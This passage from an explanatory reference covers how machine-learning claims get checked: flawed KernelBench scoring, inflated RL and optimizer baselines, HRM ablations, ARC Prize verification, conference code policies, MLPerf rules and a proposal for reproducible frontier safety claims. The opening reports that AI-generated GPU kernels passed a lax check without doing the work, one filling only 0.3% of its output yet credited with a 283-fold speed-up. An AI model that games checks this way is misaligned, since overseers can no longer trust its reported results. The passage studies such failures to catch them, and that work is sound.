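Testing on new inputs doesn't fix a scoring rule that accepts wrong answers. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that a table of zeros passed 4 of the first 60 KernelBench tasks at the precision they used. One of these tasks is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct entry is about 0.0000025. The scoring program accepted any answer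 within 0.01 of the correct one, so zero passed. One kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output and was credited with a 283-fold speed-up. Fresh inputs of the usual kind would not have exposed it, because the correct entries would still have been tiny. The team caught it because no processor could have moved the data that quickly. They propose measuring errors relative to the size of the correct answer and testing for required properties, such as rows adding up to 1.

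The KernelBench maintainers recommend a similar check against the hardware's limits. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the relevant precision:

137 billion / 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.00014 seconds

A kernel that appears to finish a multiplication faster than the hardware's physical limit allows has not done the multiplication. Outsiders can compare a reported time with this limit without access to the code, but the comparison misses any false speed-up that stays within the limit.

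Outsiders' tests can have bugs too. Agarwal and colleagues list ten mistakes of their own, two of which hid real speed-ups. In one, they gave the kernel and the PyTorch version different random weights, which made three correct kernels seem badly wrong. They caught four of the ten by running a known-good kernel through the whole test. Any hidden test should include a program like that, since otherwise a failure may be the tester's fault.

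### How much a faster kernel is worth

After all these checks, Agarwal and colleagues confirmed speed-ups from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 22 of 56 single operations, with a median of 1.235 times. They then measured how much of a real model's running time such kernels could affect. Language models spend most of their time in a few operations that specialists have already optimised heavily. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the remaining operations took up 16.8% of the time. If 37% of those run 1.235 times as fast, as the team's KernelBench results suggested, the saving is:

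16.8% × 37% × (1 − 1/1.235) ≈ 1.2%

For a model that recommends products or posts, the same reasoning gives a gain of about 8.6%, because the improvable operations take 58% of its time and the kernels for them were better. The measurements cover one type of processor and one workload size per model, so the exact percentages won't apply to other machines. But a correct benchmark result of 1.235 times can still mean a gain of about 1% in the system that people use.

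AI models can nevertheless write competitive kernels. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that their team won one first, one second and one third place in a contest with 245 submissions. Coding agents, AI models that can write and run code over many steps, wrote every line of the team's kernels.

### Reinforcement learning from a starting score that was too low

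Researchers also train language models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, using a program that rewards correct answers. In 2025, several papers reported that this worked with surprisingly little information. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, reported large gains for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B even when the program gave rewards at random.

In their 2025 post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven papers that reported gains from reinforcement learning. They compared the papers' scores for the models before that training with scores for the same models from the models' developers or from independent tests. They concluded that most of the papers had seriously underrated the starting models. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly.

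*Spurious Rewards* reported that training with random rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, from about 49% to about 70.4%. But Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the untrained model at 64.3%, and two other teams had measured it at 63.6% and 64.8%.

Gain over the paper's starting score: 70.4 − 49 = 21.4 points

Gain over the independent score: 70.4 − 64.3 = 6.1 points

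An untrained model can score 15 points below its real mathematical ability if it puts right answers in a format that the scoring program can't read, or reaches a length limit before it finishes. Training improves the score partly by teaching the model to answer in the expected format. A better prompt, a longer limit or a few solved examples could also raise the score without any training. Chandak and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have improved a model's reasoning should at least show a larger gain than these fixes produce.

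The 6.1-point figure is an unreliable estimate of the real gain because it is the difference between scores from two different scoring setups. A setup that adds 15 points to the untrained model's score might also add some to the trained model's. When a reader raised this objection, the critics agreed that retesting every model in one setup would be better, but said that as far as they knew the papers' trained weights were not public. The comparison shows that the paper's evidence for its 21.4-point gain was weak, but it doesn't establish the real gain. With the weights, an outsider could have measured it by running both models on the same 500 problems in one setup.

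In the paper, training with correct rewards gained 28.8 points from a starting score of 49%, 7.4 more than training with random rewards. That 7.4-point difference is the same whatever the starting score, but random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards when measured from 49%, and less than half when measured from 64.3%.

Random rewards may also have a real effect. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues studied GRPO, a popular training rule for language models, on a problem with two options that have the same average reward. Training should not have favoured either option, but GRPO shifted the model towards whichever it already preferred. If a model's preferred answers are mostly correct, strengthening its preferences will raise its score, even though the rewards contain no information about mathematics. Shao and colleagues had reported related findings in an appendix.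 They had also warned that spurious rewards often failed with other model families, such as Llama 3. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, traces conflicting conclusions of this type to how well the model already suits the task.

### Training optimizers and a neglected baseline

An optimizer is the rule a training program uses to adjust a model's weights after each batch of examples. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW. Training a large model is expensive, so an optimizer that reached the same quality with half the data would be very valuable. At least seven papers have claimed a speed-up of about 2 times over AdamW, but few developers have switched.

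Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that the claimed speed-ups over AdamW came from poorly tuned baselines. Many of the papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, a 2020 model. When the team changed only the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. Researchers who tuned a new optimizer but left AdamW on the old settings could therefore report up to a twofold speed-up even if their optimizer was no faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

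Giving two optimizers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair. For example, the best value for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, was about 0.1 for the AdamW optimizer and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar one, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them.

The team instead tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, changing one setting at a time and trying every value on a list. They kept a new value if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this across the settings until no change helped. In one example, this lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. They did the full search for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then retuned only the settings whose best values had changed between them. For the largest models, they predicted the settings from the pattern at smaller sizes. A full search for AdamW at the largest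 size lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the predicted settings.

To calculate a speed-up, the team trained AdamW on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to its final losses. If a new optimizer reached a certain loss with 10 billion tokens and the curve showed that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up was 1.3.

| Model size (parameters) | Best speed-up over tuned AdamW |
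|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4 times |
| 300 million and 520 million | About 1.3 times |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 times |

The fastest optimizers, such as Muon and Soap, use matrix multiplication to update each layer's weights together, while AdamW updates each weight separately. They were faster than AdamW at every size tested, but their lead shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, their faster training no longer improved results on other benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. The speed-ups are measured by the amount of training data needed, not by time. The extra calculations can make each training step up to 10% longer, which could cancel most of a 1.1x speed-up.

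The Soap paper had claimed a speed-up of 1.4 times, one of the smallest claims and the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. It was also one of the few papers to tune AdamW separately. The Sophia paper had claimed 2 times, but Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up for models below 500 million parameters. Sophia's developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not shuffle the training data completely, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. Three of the new study's four authors, Hall, Ma and Liang, had also worked on Sophia, so in this part of the check they were correcting their own result.

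Tuning can show that a claimed gain depended on a weak baseline, but nobody can prove that a baseline is as good as it could be. Changing one setting at a time can miss a good combination. The best settings also depend on the equipment. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 and found that two other optimizers, Mars and AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most carefully tuned runs used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, which suits a few processors, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Each ranking may be correct for people whose hardware suits the batch sizes tested.

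The experiments also only covered models up to 1.2 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. The team's fitted curve predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion, but that is an extrapolation from 16 runs. However, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a much larger model, with a version of Muon. That is some evidence that Muon is practical at scale, but without an equally tuned AdamW run to compare against, we can't tell how much Muon helped.

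### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. HRM had 27 million parameters, far fewer than most language models. Sapient reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Sapient attributed the score to a brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module guides a fast module that handles the details. Posts about HRM on X had more than 4 million views.

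ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested the model on 100 unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, the model scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

The drop from 41% to 32% is weak evidence of a problem. The hidden tasks may be harder than the public ones, and with only 100 of them, the 95% confidence interval around 32% is roughly 23% to 41%. A model that had only fitted the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. ARC Prize called 32% impressive for such a small model, and the run cost about $150.

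The hidden test confirmed that the model worked, but not Sapient's explanation of why. To test the explanation, the team used ablation, which means changing one part of the system at a time. They first replaced HRM's two modules with a same-sized transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The transformer version scored within about 5 points of HRM. HRM also used more computing, and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings, so the two-module design may contribute less than those 5 points.

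HRM also feeds its answer back into itself and revises it several times. The paper had said little about this process, but it made a much larger difference. Allowing one revision instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes in total doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one when answering still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

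The team also examined the training data. Sapient had trained the model on the example pairs of 960 tasks, including the 400 public tasks it would later be tested on. Sapient left out the answers to the test grids, so this was not leakage. But when the team trained the model on the examples from those 400 tasks alone, it still scored 31%. So most of the score came from learning the specific puzzles in the test, and the other 560 tasks added about 10 points. The model also identifies each puzzle by a number it has to see in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it again. A user who gave the finished model a new puzzle, as the fifth check requires, would get nothing useful.

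Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that they had also tried showing the model a puzzle's examples directly. They said this worked well with larger datasets, but that puzzle ID numbers worked much better with as little data as ARC provides. ARC Prize did not test this.

Ablation shows what a score depends on in one setup, so it can't show that a part is useless elsewhere. ARC Prize did not repeat the tests on the Sudoku puzzles and mazes that Sapient had also used. Ablation can also mislead when two parts do the same job, because removing either one alone changes little. The results for the two modules were also mixed, since running them for more or fewer steps than Sapient had chosen lowered the score.

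However, later work supports the main finding. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats the repeated passes as the essential part of HRM and says that two separate ablation studies found that the two-module design was not the main source of its performance. The paper modifies HRM in several ways, raising its score on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, who did one of the ablation studies, built a simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, and her paper won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards. The ablations contradicted the explanation that made HRM famous, but they also showed other researchers which part was worth developing.

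### How ARC Prize verifies entries

ARC Prize could test HRM on new puzzles because it keeps part of its benchmark secret. It had earlier compared programs' scores on public and hidden tasks in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. Icecuber, a program that had won a previous competition, scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on hidden ones, while a program by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. The public scores alone would have made the two look almost equally good.

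ARC Prize currently calls a score verified only if its own staff have run the system on hidden tasks. Independent developers first submit to a community leaderboard, where entries get a light review and normally stay unverified. The organisation's board then picks exceptional entries for a full check. The developer has to publish everything needed to run the system, not just the weights. Staff read the code to make sure it follows the rules and doesn't record the hidden tasks or send them to unknown services. They then swap in the hidden tasks and start the program with one click. It has to finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000, and staff may reject it if they need to repair anything by hand.

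The public and hidden scores must also be within 10 points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for the newer, interactive ARC-AGI-3. The margins differ because the public and hidden tasks are not equally hard in every version. HRM's 9-point drop would pass under the current rule, but icecuber's 22-point drop would not.

Hidden tasks don't stay completely hidden. ARC Prize has to send its tasks to a company's servers to test a commercial model, so it requires the company to agree not to keep them, and it replaces the benchmark about once a year. Several AI companies also donate to ARC Prize. It publishes their names and says they have no influence over testing. A panel of outside academics reviews its methods but not individual results.

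Each verified score comes from a single run, so a small difference between two entries may be luck. Verification also covers only the score, not which part of the system produced it. HRM's 32% was valid, but without the later tests that replaced its modules, readers would still have credited the wrong part of the system.

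## What do journals, conferences and benchmark bodies check?

At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three largest machine-learning conferences, reviewers of ordinary papers have to read the paper but don't have to read the code, and nobody has to run it. NeurIPS received 6,743 papers in 2019, and volunteer reviewers had to judge them within a few months. ARC Prize, a benchmark body, runs the programs that it verifies, but it selects only a few.

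Some other organisations do more. The numbers in the table's last column stand for the five checks: the code runs (1), it matches the described method (2), it gives the reported result (3), the gain survives a fair comparison (4), and it works for others on new inputs (5).

| Process | Who checks | What they have to do | What the author gains | Checks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Volunteer reviewers | Read the paper | A prestigious publication | None directly, though a reader may spot an unfair baseline (4) |
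| Artifact evaluation | A separate committee, usually after acceptance | Install and run the authors' code | A badge on the paper | 1, and 3 for some badges |
| Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge | Any researcher, then a journal's reviewers | Repeat published work and report on it | Nothing directly, since the publication goes to the person who checked | 3, sometimes 4 and 5 |
| Journal of Open Source Software | Volunteer reviewers, in public | Install the software and test its main functions | A citable paper | 1 and part of 2 |
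| MLPerf, a benchmark of computing speed | Rival companies | Read the code and logs | A result to advertise | 2 and 4, with logs as evidence for 3 |

### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a code policy, a checklist for authors and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports on all three.

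Under its code policy, NeurIPS expected but did not require code for accepted papers that tested a new algorithm, and authors could wait until the final version to submit it. About 40% of papers had code at submission, and 74.4% had it by the final version, compared with less than 50% the year before. The policy does not explain all of the increase, because ICML reached 67% the same year and Coakley and colleagues found that sharing was already growing before conferences introduced checklists.

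Some researchers had opposed any such policy because data may be confidential, companies own some of the software, and few people can afford to repeat the largest experiments. They also argued that re-running faulty code repeats its mistakes, whereas writing new code from the paper's description may reveal them. Pineau and colleagues agreed that writing new code is valuable but replied that a result is much easier to verify with the original code than without it. Both points are sound, since re-running code with data leakage only repeats the leak, but reading the code can expose it.

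The organisers then asked reviewers what they had done with the code. Reviewers reported 5,298 cases in which a paper came with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of these cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315 (25%). The organisers did not ask whether reviewers had run the code, and the share who did was probably much lower. In another 3,881 cases, the reviewer wished the authors had supplied code.

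Authors had to complete the checklist, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about their methods, data, code and statistics. Some answers were hard to believe. For 36% of submissions, authors answered that error bars, which show the uncertainty in a result, did not apply to their work, although only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory. Reviewers confirmed that code was present for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. Some reviewers may have missed a file or a link, but this was one of the easiest answers to verify.

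Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Reviewers gave higher scores to papers with code, but careful authors may both share code and write better papers. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the measures affected the quality of the work. NeurIPS had introduced them for everyone at once, so there was no comparable group of papers without them.

### The code rules in 2026

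Code is still optional for most papers. NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload it, ideally in a form that runs on its own, and asks for an explanation if it doesn't. However, reviewers don't have to read the code, because it counts as supplementary material.

NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers without one before review. In its author template, NeurIPS states that "No" is an acceptable answer to the question about open code and data. Reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Authors must still offer some reasonable way to reproduce or verify their results, which for a language model can be access to a version they host. Hosted access is weaker evidence than released weights, as the argument over Reflection 70B's private service showed.

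ICML considers whether code is available when deciding on papers, but reviewers can choose whether to open it. Its reviewer instructions list "inadequate reproducibility" as a possible reason for a score of 2 out of 6, which means rejection. A reviewer can cite that reason when a paper gives too few details, without opening the code.

ICLR recommends that authors include a paragraph pointing to anything that would help others reproduce the work. It encourages reviewers to look at the code but does not require them to. ICLR kept these policies for its 2027 conference, which has decisions due on 9 December 2026, and added a compulsory statement about the use of AI. ICLR also publishes its reviews while discussion is still open, and anyone with an account can comment under their own name. An outsider who runs the code and gets a different score can therefore report the difference before the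 conference decides.

NeurIPS has a separate track with stricter rules for papers about benchmarks and datasets. NeurIPS (2026) requires any code submitted to this track to be documented and executable, and treats it as part of the submission rather than an optional extra. Automated programs check new datasets. NeurIPS can also remove a paper if its authors don't release the dataset or if they change it enough to invalidate the reviews. Stricter rules make sense here because other researchers will use a benchmark to judge their own methods, so a fault in it can affect hundreds of papers.

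Even in this track, reviewers take a risk when they run code. NeurIPS warns them that the submission system doesn't vet code for security and recommends running it in a container, a virtual machine or an isolated cloud computer. A reviewer who follows this advice has to set up that environment before finding out whether the code installs.

### The Papers with Code checklist

For advice on what to release, NeurIPS still sends authors to the guide by Papers with Code. That guide includes the ML Code Completeness Checklist, which has five items:

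1. a list of the software that the code depends on
2. the training code
3. the evaluation code
4. the trained model
5. a README with a table of results and the exact commands that produce them.

Anyone can go through this list in a few minutes. The last item is the most useful because it links each published number to a command that other people can try. But the list checks only what the repository contains, not whether any of it works. Four of the six repositories that failed for Arvan and colleagues would have met most of the list's requirements.

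Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site in July 2025. The guide is still on GitHub, but readers lost the pages that linked papers to implementations and ranked methods by benchmark score. The closure made code harder to find but did not remove any real test of it, because the site's volunteers mostly copied scores from papers and did not re-run the experiments.

### Artifact evaluation and badges

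In artifact evaluation, a committee tests the code, data and other material behind a paper. Members are often PhD students and other early-career researchers. They install the software, follow the authors' instructions and report problems, which the authors can usually fix during the review. Authors can normally choose whether to take part, and a failure doesn't change the decision to accept the paper.

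The practice began in other parts of computer science before AI. SIGMOD, a database conference, began testing repeatability in 2008. Pineau and colleagues report that its organisers recommended focusing on accepted papers, which more people are likely to use, and that the vast majority of authors found the process helpful.

ACM awards separate badges for different findings, so a reader needs to know which badge a paper has. "Artifacts Available" means that the authors have put their material in a permanent public archive, which doesn't show that the code runs. A paper earns the "Functional" badge if the committee finds the material documented, complete and runnable. The "Reusable" badge requires better documentation and structure. The strongest badges are for main results that other people have obtained, either with the authors' material ("Results Reproduced") or without it ("Results Replicated").

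None of the badges shows that a comparison was fair. A committee could run the leaky civil war code, get the published numbers and correctly award a badge for reproducing them. A missing badge is weak evidence against a paper, since the authors may never have applied for one.

### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018. Participants choose a published paper, try to reproduce its claims and write a report. Participants in the 2019 NeurIPS edition signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about one in eight of those accepted. The organisers' reviewers assessed 84 reports. Many participants were students doing a course project.

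People who reproduce published results get little credit, because machine-learning conferences mostly reward new methods and higher scores. The organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) have tried to change that by finding better places to publish reproductions. Early reports appeared in ReScience, a journal for reproductions of computational research. Since 2023, participants have published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which accepts submissions year-round. The challenge held its own conference at Princeton in 2025 and is an official track of NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*.

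A report must first pass TMLR's ordinary peer review. TMLR gives qualifying reports a reproducibility certification, a label for work whose main purpose is to test published claims. The challenge's committee then briefly checks that the report suits the track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits reports to work published in leading venues since 2025 and allows confirmations, partial successes and failures. The certification covers only the report, which may conclude that the original result was wrong.

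The organisers particularly want reports that go beyond a re-run and test a claim on other data or other models, which can reveal an unfair comparison or a method that works only on its original benchmark. They dislike sorting papers into "reproducible" and "not reproducible", because a paper often makes several claims and only some of them can be reproduced. However, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the results, because participants choose which papers to test. For example, a student with one graphics processor will avoid a paper whose experiments need a thousand.

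The original authors don't have to respond or correct anything after a failed reproduction. A related proposal would create a separate conference track for refutations.

### The Journal of Open Source Software

The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) publishes short papers about research software, but its reviewers mainly check the software itself. They post their reviews in a public GitHub issue, where anyone can read their comments and the author's replies.

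An earlier version of JOSS's *Review criteria* instructs reviewers to install the software and verify its core functions. Authors should ideally supply automated tests that run whenever the code changes, but they may instead give written steps for the reviewer to follow by hand, such as running a sample file and comparing the output. The journal does not accept software if the reviewer has no objective way to check whether it works. By that rule, a repository like Gomez's unofficial Tree of Thoughts, with broken imports and no evaluation, would have needed repairs before publication.

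JOSS has the reviewer fill in a checklist, unlike NeurIPS, where the author does it. According to JOSS's *Review checklist*, a review is generally incomplete until the reviewer has ticked every box. JOSS asks reviewers to finish within four to six weeks and normally gives authors another four to six weeks to make changes. An ordinary conference review would not give authors a comparable opportunity to repair a broken program and have the same reviewer try it again.

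JOSS review doesn't establish whether a new AI method is good. A JOSS paper describes software, so it may include no score to reproduce or baseline to compare against. A library can install easily and pass all its tests but still implement a method that is no better than an older one.

JOSS has changed what it looks for because of AI-written code. Authors may use generative AI, but they must disclose it and keep a human responsible for overseeing the work. In January 2026 the editors also narrowed the journal's scope, in an announcement subtitled "From code to human creativity and design". Under the current *Review criteria*, reviewers look for clear research impact or scholarly significance. The journal applied the new scope even to papers already waiting for review, and apologised to authors whose software no longer qualified (JOSS, 2026).

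The reason for the change is that a coding agent can now produce a tidy package with documentation and tests in a few hours, so those features are no longer much evidence that somebody has thought hard about a research problem. Evidence that other researchers use the software is harder to generate and more relevant to whether it works for them. But evidence of use does not replace testing, since people used the training libraries with the gradient accumulation bug for years.

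### MLPerf and the strictest kind of reference implementation

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI computing, run by the industry group MLCommons. Its training benchmarks measure how long a computer takes to train a given model to a given quality. MLPerf's reference implementations are official, whereas most others in AI research become the reference through use. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, a working group with members from across the industry writes both the reference implementations and the rules.

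Companies need to rewrite the reference code because a program written for one kind of chip may run badly, or not at all, on another. But a company that can change the program can also make the task easier. MLPerf's rules therefore have to allow changes that use the hardware better while forbidding changes to what the model learns and how. Mattson (2020) sets out the process in a slide presentation:

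1. The company downloads the reference implementation, reads the rules and joins the working group of submitters.
2. It rewrites the benchmark for its own computer system.
3. It tunes the hyperparameters on an approved list, using only approved values. In an early recommendation benchmark, for example, it could choose between two versions of the Adam optimizer and adjust the learning rate and two other settings.
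4. It runs the benchmark a required number of times. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest.
5. It hands in its code and the logs from every run by a deadline.
6. All the submitters review one another's work. They can also copy hyperparameters from a rival and submit again.
7. MLPerf publishes the results, code and logs.

Each of these rules addresses a common problem in AI papers. Since companies submit the logs of all their runs, they can't report only the luckiest one. The number of runs depends on the task. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* lists 40 for a medical imaging benchmark, 10 for a recommendation system and 3 for a large language model. MLPerf accepts a much rougher average for the language model because it is so expensive to train. Dropping the fastest and slowest of its three runs leaves only one.

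The right to copy hyperparameters makes comparisons fairer by addressing the problem of poorly tuned baselines, which Wen and colleagues found in research on optimizers. If one company finds a better learning rate, its rivals can use it before the results are published, so differences in the final times are more likely to come from the computers.

The most distinctive rule uses reference convergence points. Training "converges" when the model reaches the required quality, and the total time depends on two things:

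time to train = examples needed / examples processed per second

Suppose the reference implementation needs 10 million training examples and a company's computer processes 20,000 a second, so training takes 500 seconds. If the company changed the training method so that the model needed only 8 million examples, training would take 400 seconds. The company could advertise a 20% shorter time even though its computer was no faster.

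MLPerf records how much training the reference implementation needs, in what it calls convergence points, and a program compares each submission with them. According to Dell Technologies, this is meant to catch submissions that converge faster than the reference. Slides from 2021 by Kanter, who heads MLPerf, already list the convergence points as part of its standard method. In one language-model benchmark from the November 2025 round, AMD could adjust the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up (the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises), but its results still had to agree with the convergence points.

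The check only catches submissions that need fewer examples than the reference. A submission that needs more can pass, because the extra training only slows the company's own result. Some bugs could therefore go undetected, as long as the model eventually reaches the target quality. In ordinary research, a method that learns from fewer examples would be a discovery. MLPerf has an open division for entries that change the model or the method, but its main comparisons are about hardware.

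The reviewers are also competitors, who can understand the code and have a commercial reason to look for violations, a much stronger motive than most conference reviewers have. They also have a conflict of interest, which the rules openly accept. Because competitors sit on the committee, MLCommons lets members vote on matters that affect their own company's submissions. It also keeps deliberations and votes confidential, so an outsider can inspect the published code and logs but may never learn which submission the committee argued about or why it allowed a disputed technique.

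This amount of work is worthwhile for companies that sell hardware. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) lists the 20 organisations that submitted to the November 2025 round, and only one was a university. A typical research group couldn't afford 40 runs, and no rival has a financial reason to read its code. But any group could release the logs of all its runs, or record how much training its reference code needs, so that people who rewrite the code can compare their versions with the original.

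### Safety claims that outsiders can't reproduce

All these processes rely on reviewers being allowed to see the code. But for some claims about the safety of advanced AI, releasing the tests could be dangerous. For example, a set of prompts that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon may be useful to someone who wants to make one.

In May 2026, four University of Oxford researchers argued in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) that the most consequential claims often come with the least evidence that others can examine. They cite an index on which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025. They also discuss Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organisations ran evaluations,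 but important sections of the risk assessment remained redacted.

The proposal covers papers that claim a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or ready for release. It would not cover a paper that only reports a benchmark score, unless the score came from a test of a dangerous ability such as autonomous hacking or self-replication. Authors would list each safety claim and state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions and with what uncertainty. They would then place each claim in one of three tiers.

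| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong claim, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not that a model is safe to release |

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper claims that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts about weapons. The panel would see the prompts, the scoring instructions and the reasons for the threshold. The paper also reports refusal rates on a public set of prompts, which anyone could re-test, and no increase in incidents during 90 days of monitoring after release. Outsiders can't examine the monitoring data, so the paper may present it as context but not as a reason to consider the model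 safe.

In the first year, NeurIPS would only add questions to its checklist. In the second year, it would test a panel of five to seven people on at most five papers. Panel members would be independent academics or staff of government AI safety institutes, and would have to step aside if they had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years. The panel would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. From the third year, papers would carry labels like ACM's badges, and authors who claimed secrecy in bad faith would face rejection.

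The proposal has reasonable precedents. ACM already lets reviewers examine proprietary material that authors don't release, and hospitals' ethics boards review confidential patient data. But the panel might leak dangerous details, or its members might be too close to the companies, since few people have the necessary expertise. Vishwarupe and colleagues address these risks with access records, fixed terms and the five-year rule. These would reduce both risks, but the five-year rule would also disqualify many of the few people able to do the job. A test before release also may not predict how a model behaves afterwards. The proposal wouldn't solve that, but it would require authors to describe how the test differs from real use.

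The most serious difficulty is that companies can publish safety claims on their own websites instead of at NeurIPS, and stricter rules might encourage them to. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review and that regulators give it weight. Their main example weakens this reply, because the Mythos claims appeared in company reports, which the proposal would not have covered. The rules could still improve NeurIPS papers, but governments or the companies themselves would need to set similar requirements for most of the claims behind decisions to release a model.

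### Time, money and the number of papers

The cost of running code explains much of why conferences don't require it. Muttakin and colleagues spent about 650 hours on 100 software packages, or 6.5 hours each. If reviewers had spent that long on every NeurIPS submission in 2019, the total would have been:

6,743 papers × 6.5 hours ≈ 43,800 hours

That is about 22 years of full-time work for one person. Checking only the roughly 1,420 accepted papers would have taken about 9,200 hours, or four to five years. These figures are for one tester per paper and exclude the cost of training large models, which can exceed $1 million for a single reproduction. A conference could reduce the work much further by testing a random sample. Testing 100 accepted papers would take about 650 hours, and every author would know that somebody might run their code.

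Reviewers often disagree even when they only have to read the paper. In 2014 NeurIPS gave 10% of its submissions to two separate groups of reviewers, and Pineau and colleagues recall that the groups disagreed about 57% of the papers on the accepted list. A checklist can't remove this kind of luck, and its answers take time to verify. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wielinga (2026) describes checking the answers by hand as a significant burden and tests whether language models could extract them. Automated audits might eventually help check the code as well.

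The number of papers keeps growing, partly because AI makes them easier to write. ICML complains of authors who submit many papers that differ only slightly, and now requires them to cite and discuss their own related submissions. ICLR has limited each author to 20 papers for 2027 because rising submissions are straining its reviewing. Researchers may submit only one if nobody on their team has published at a major machine-learning venue.

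## What can maintainers do to show that an implementation works?

Conferences rarely run the code behind a paper, so most of the evidence that an implementation works has to come from its maintainers. They know the code better than any reviewer, and they write the page visitors read first. Some of the practices below take an hour, while others need expensive hardware or many volunteers.

### Status labels

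The easiest thing maintainers can do is put a short status note at the top of the README. It should cover who wrote the code, whether trained weights exist, which results someone has reproduced, and what is known to fail.

The README of *nanoGPT*, Andrej Karpathy's small program for training language models, has a good example of the third item. It names the file to run and the result that the file reproduces, the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. It also lists the training data, the hardware (eight A100 processors) and the time needed (about four days), so anyone with that hardware can test the claim. By contrast, the unofficial implementation of Tree of Thoughts advertised a 70% gain without naming a model or a task.

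Admitting a known fault is just as useful. *modded nanogpt remixed* offers two baselines for comparing optimizers, one with Adam and one with Muon. Its maintainer warns that the baselines also differ in other ways. The Adam version uses the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, while the Muon version limits extreme output scores. The optimizers may therefore not be the cause of a difference in results. The maintainer lacked the computing power to tune these differences away and asks for help.

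A note also needs exact versions. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) reports versioning faults in 32.2% of the papers it examined, including unspecified library versions and phrases such as "latest model release", which become ambiguous as soon as the company releases another model.

The invented program for questions about rental contracts, from the start of this reference, could carry this note:

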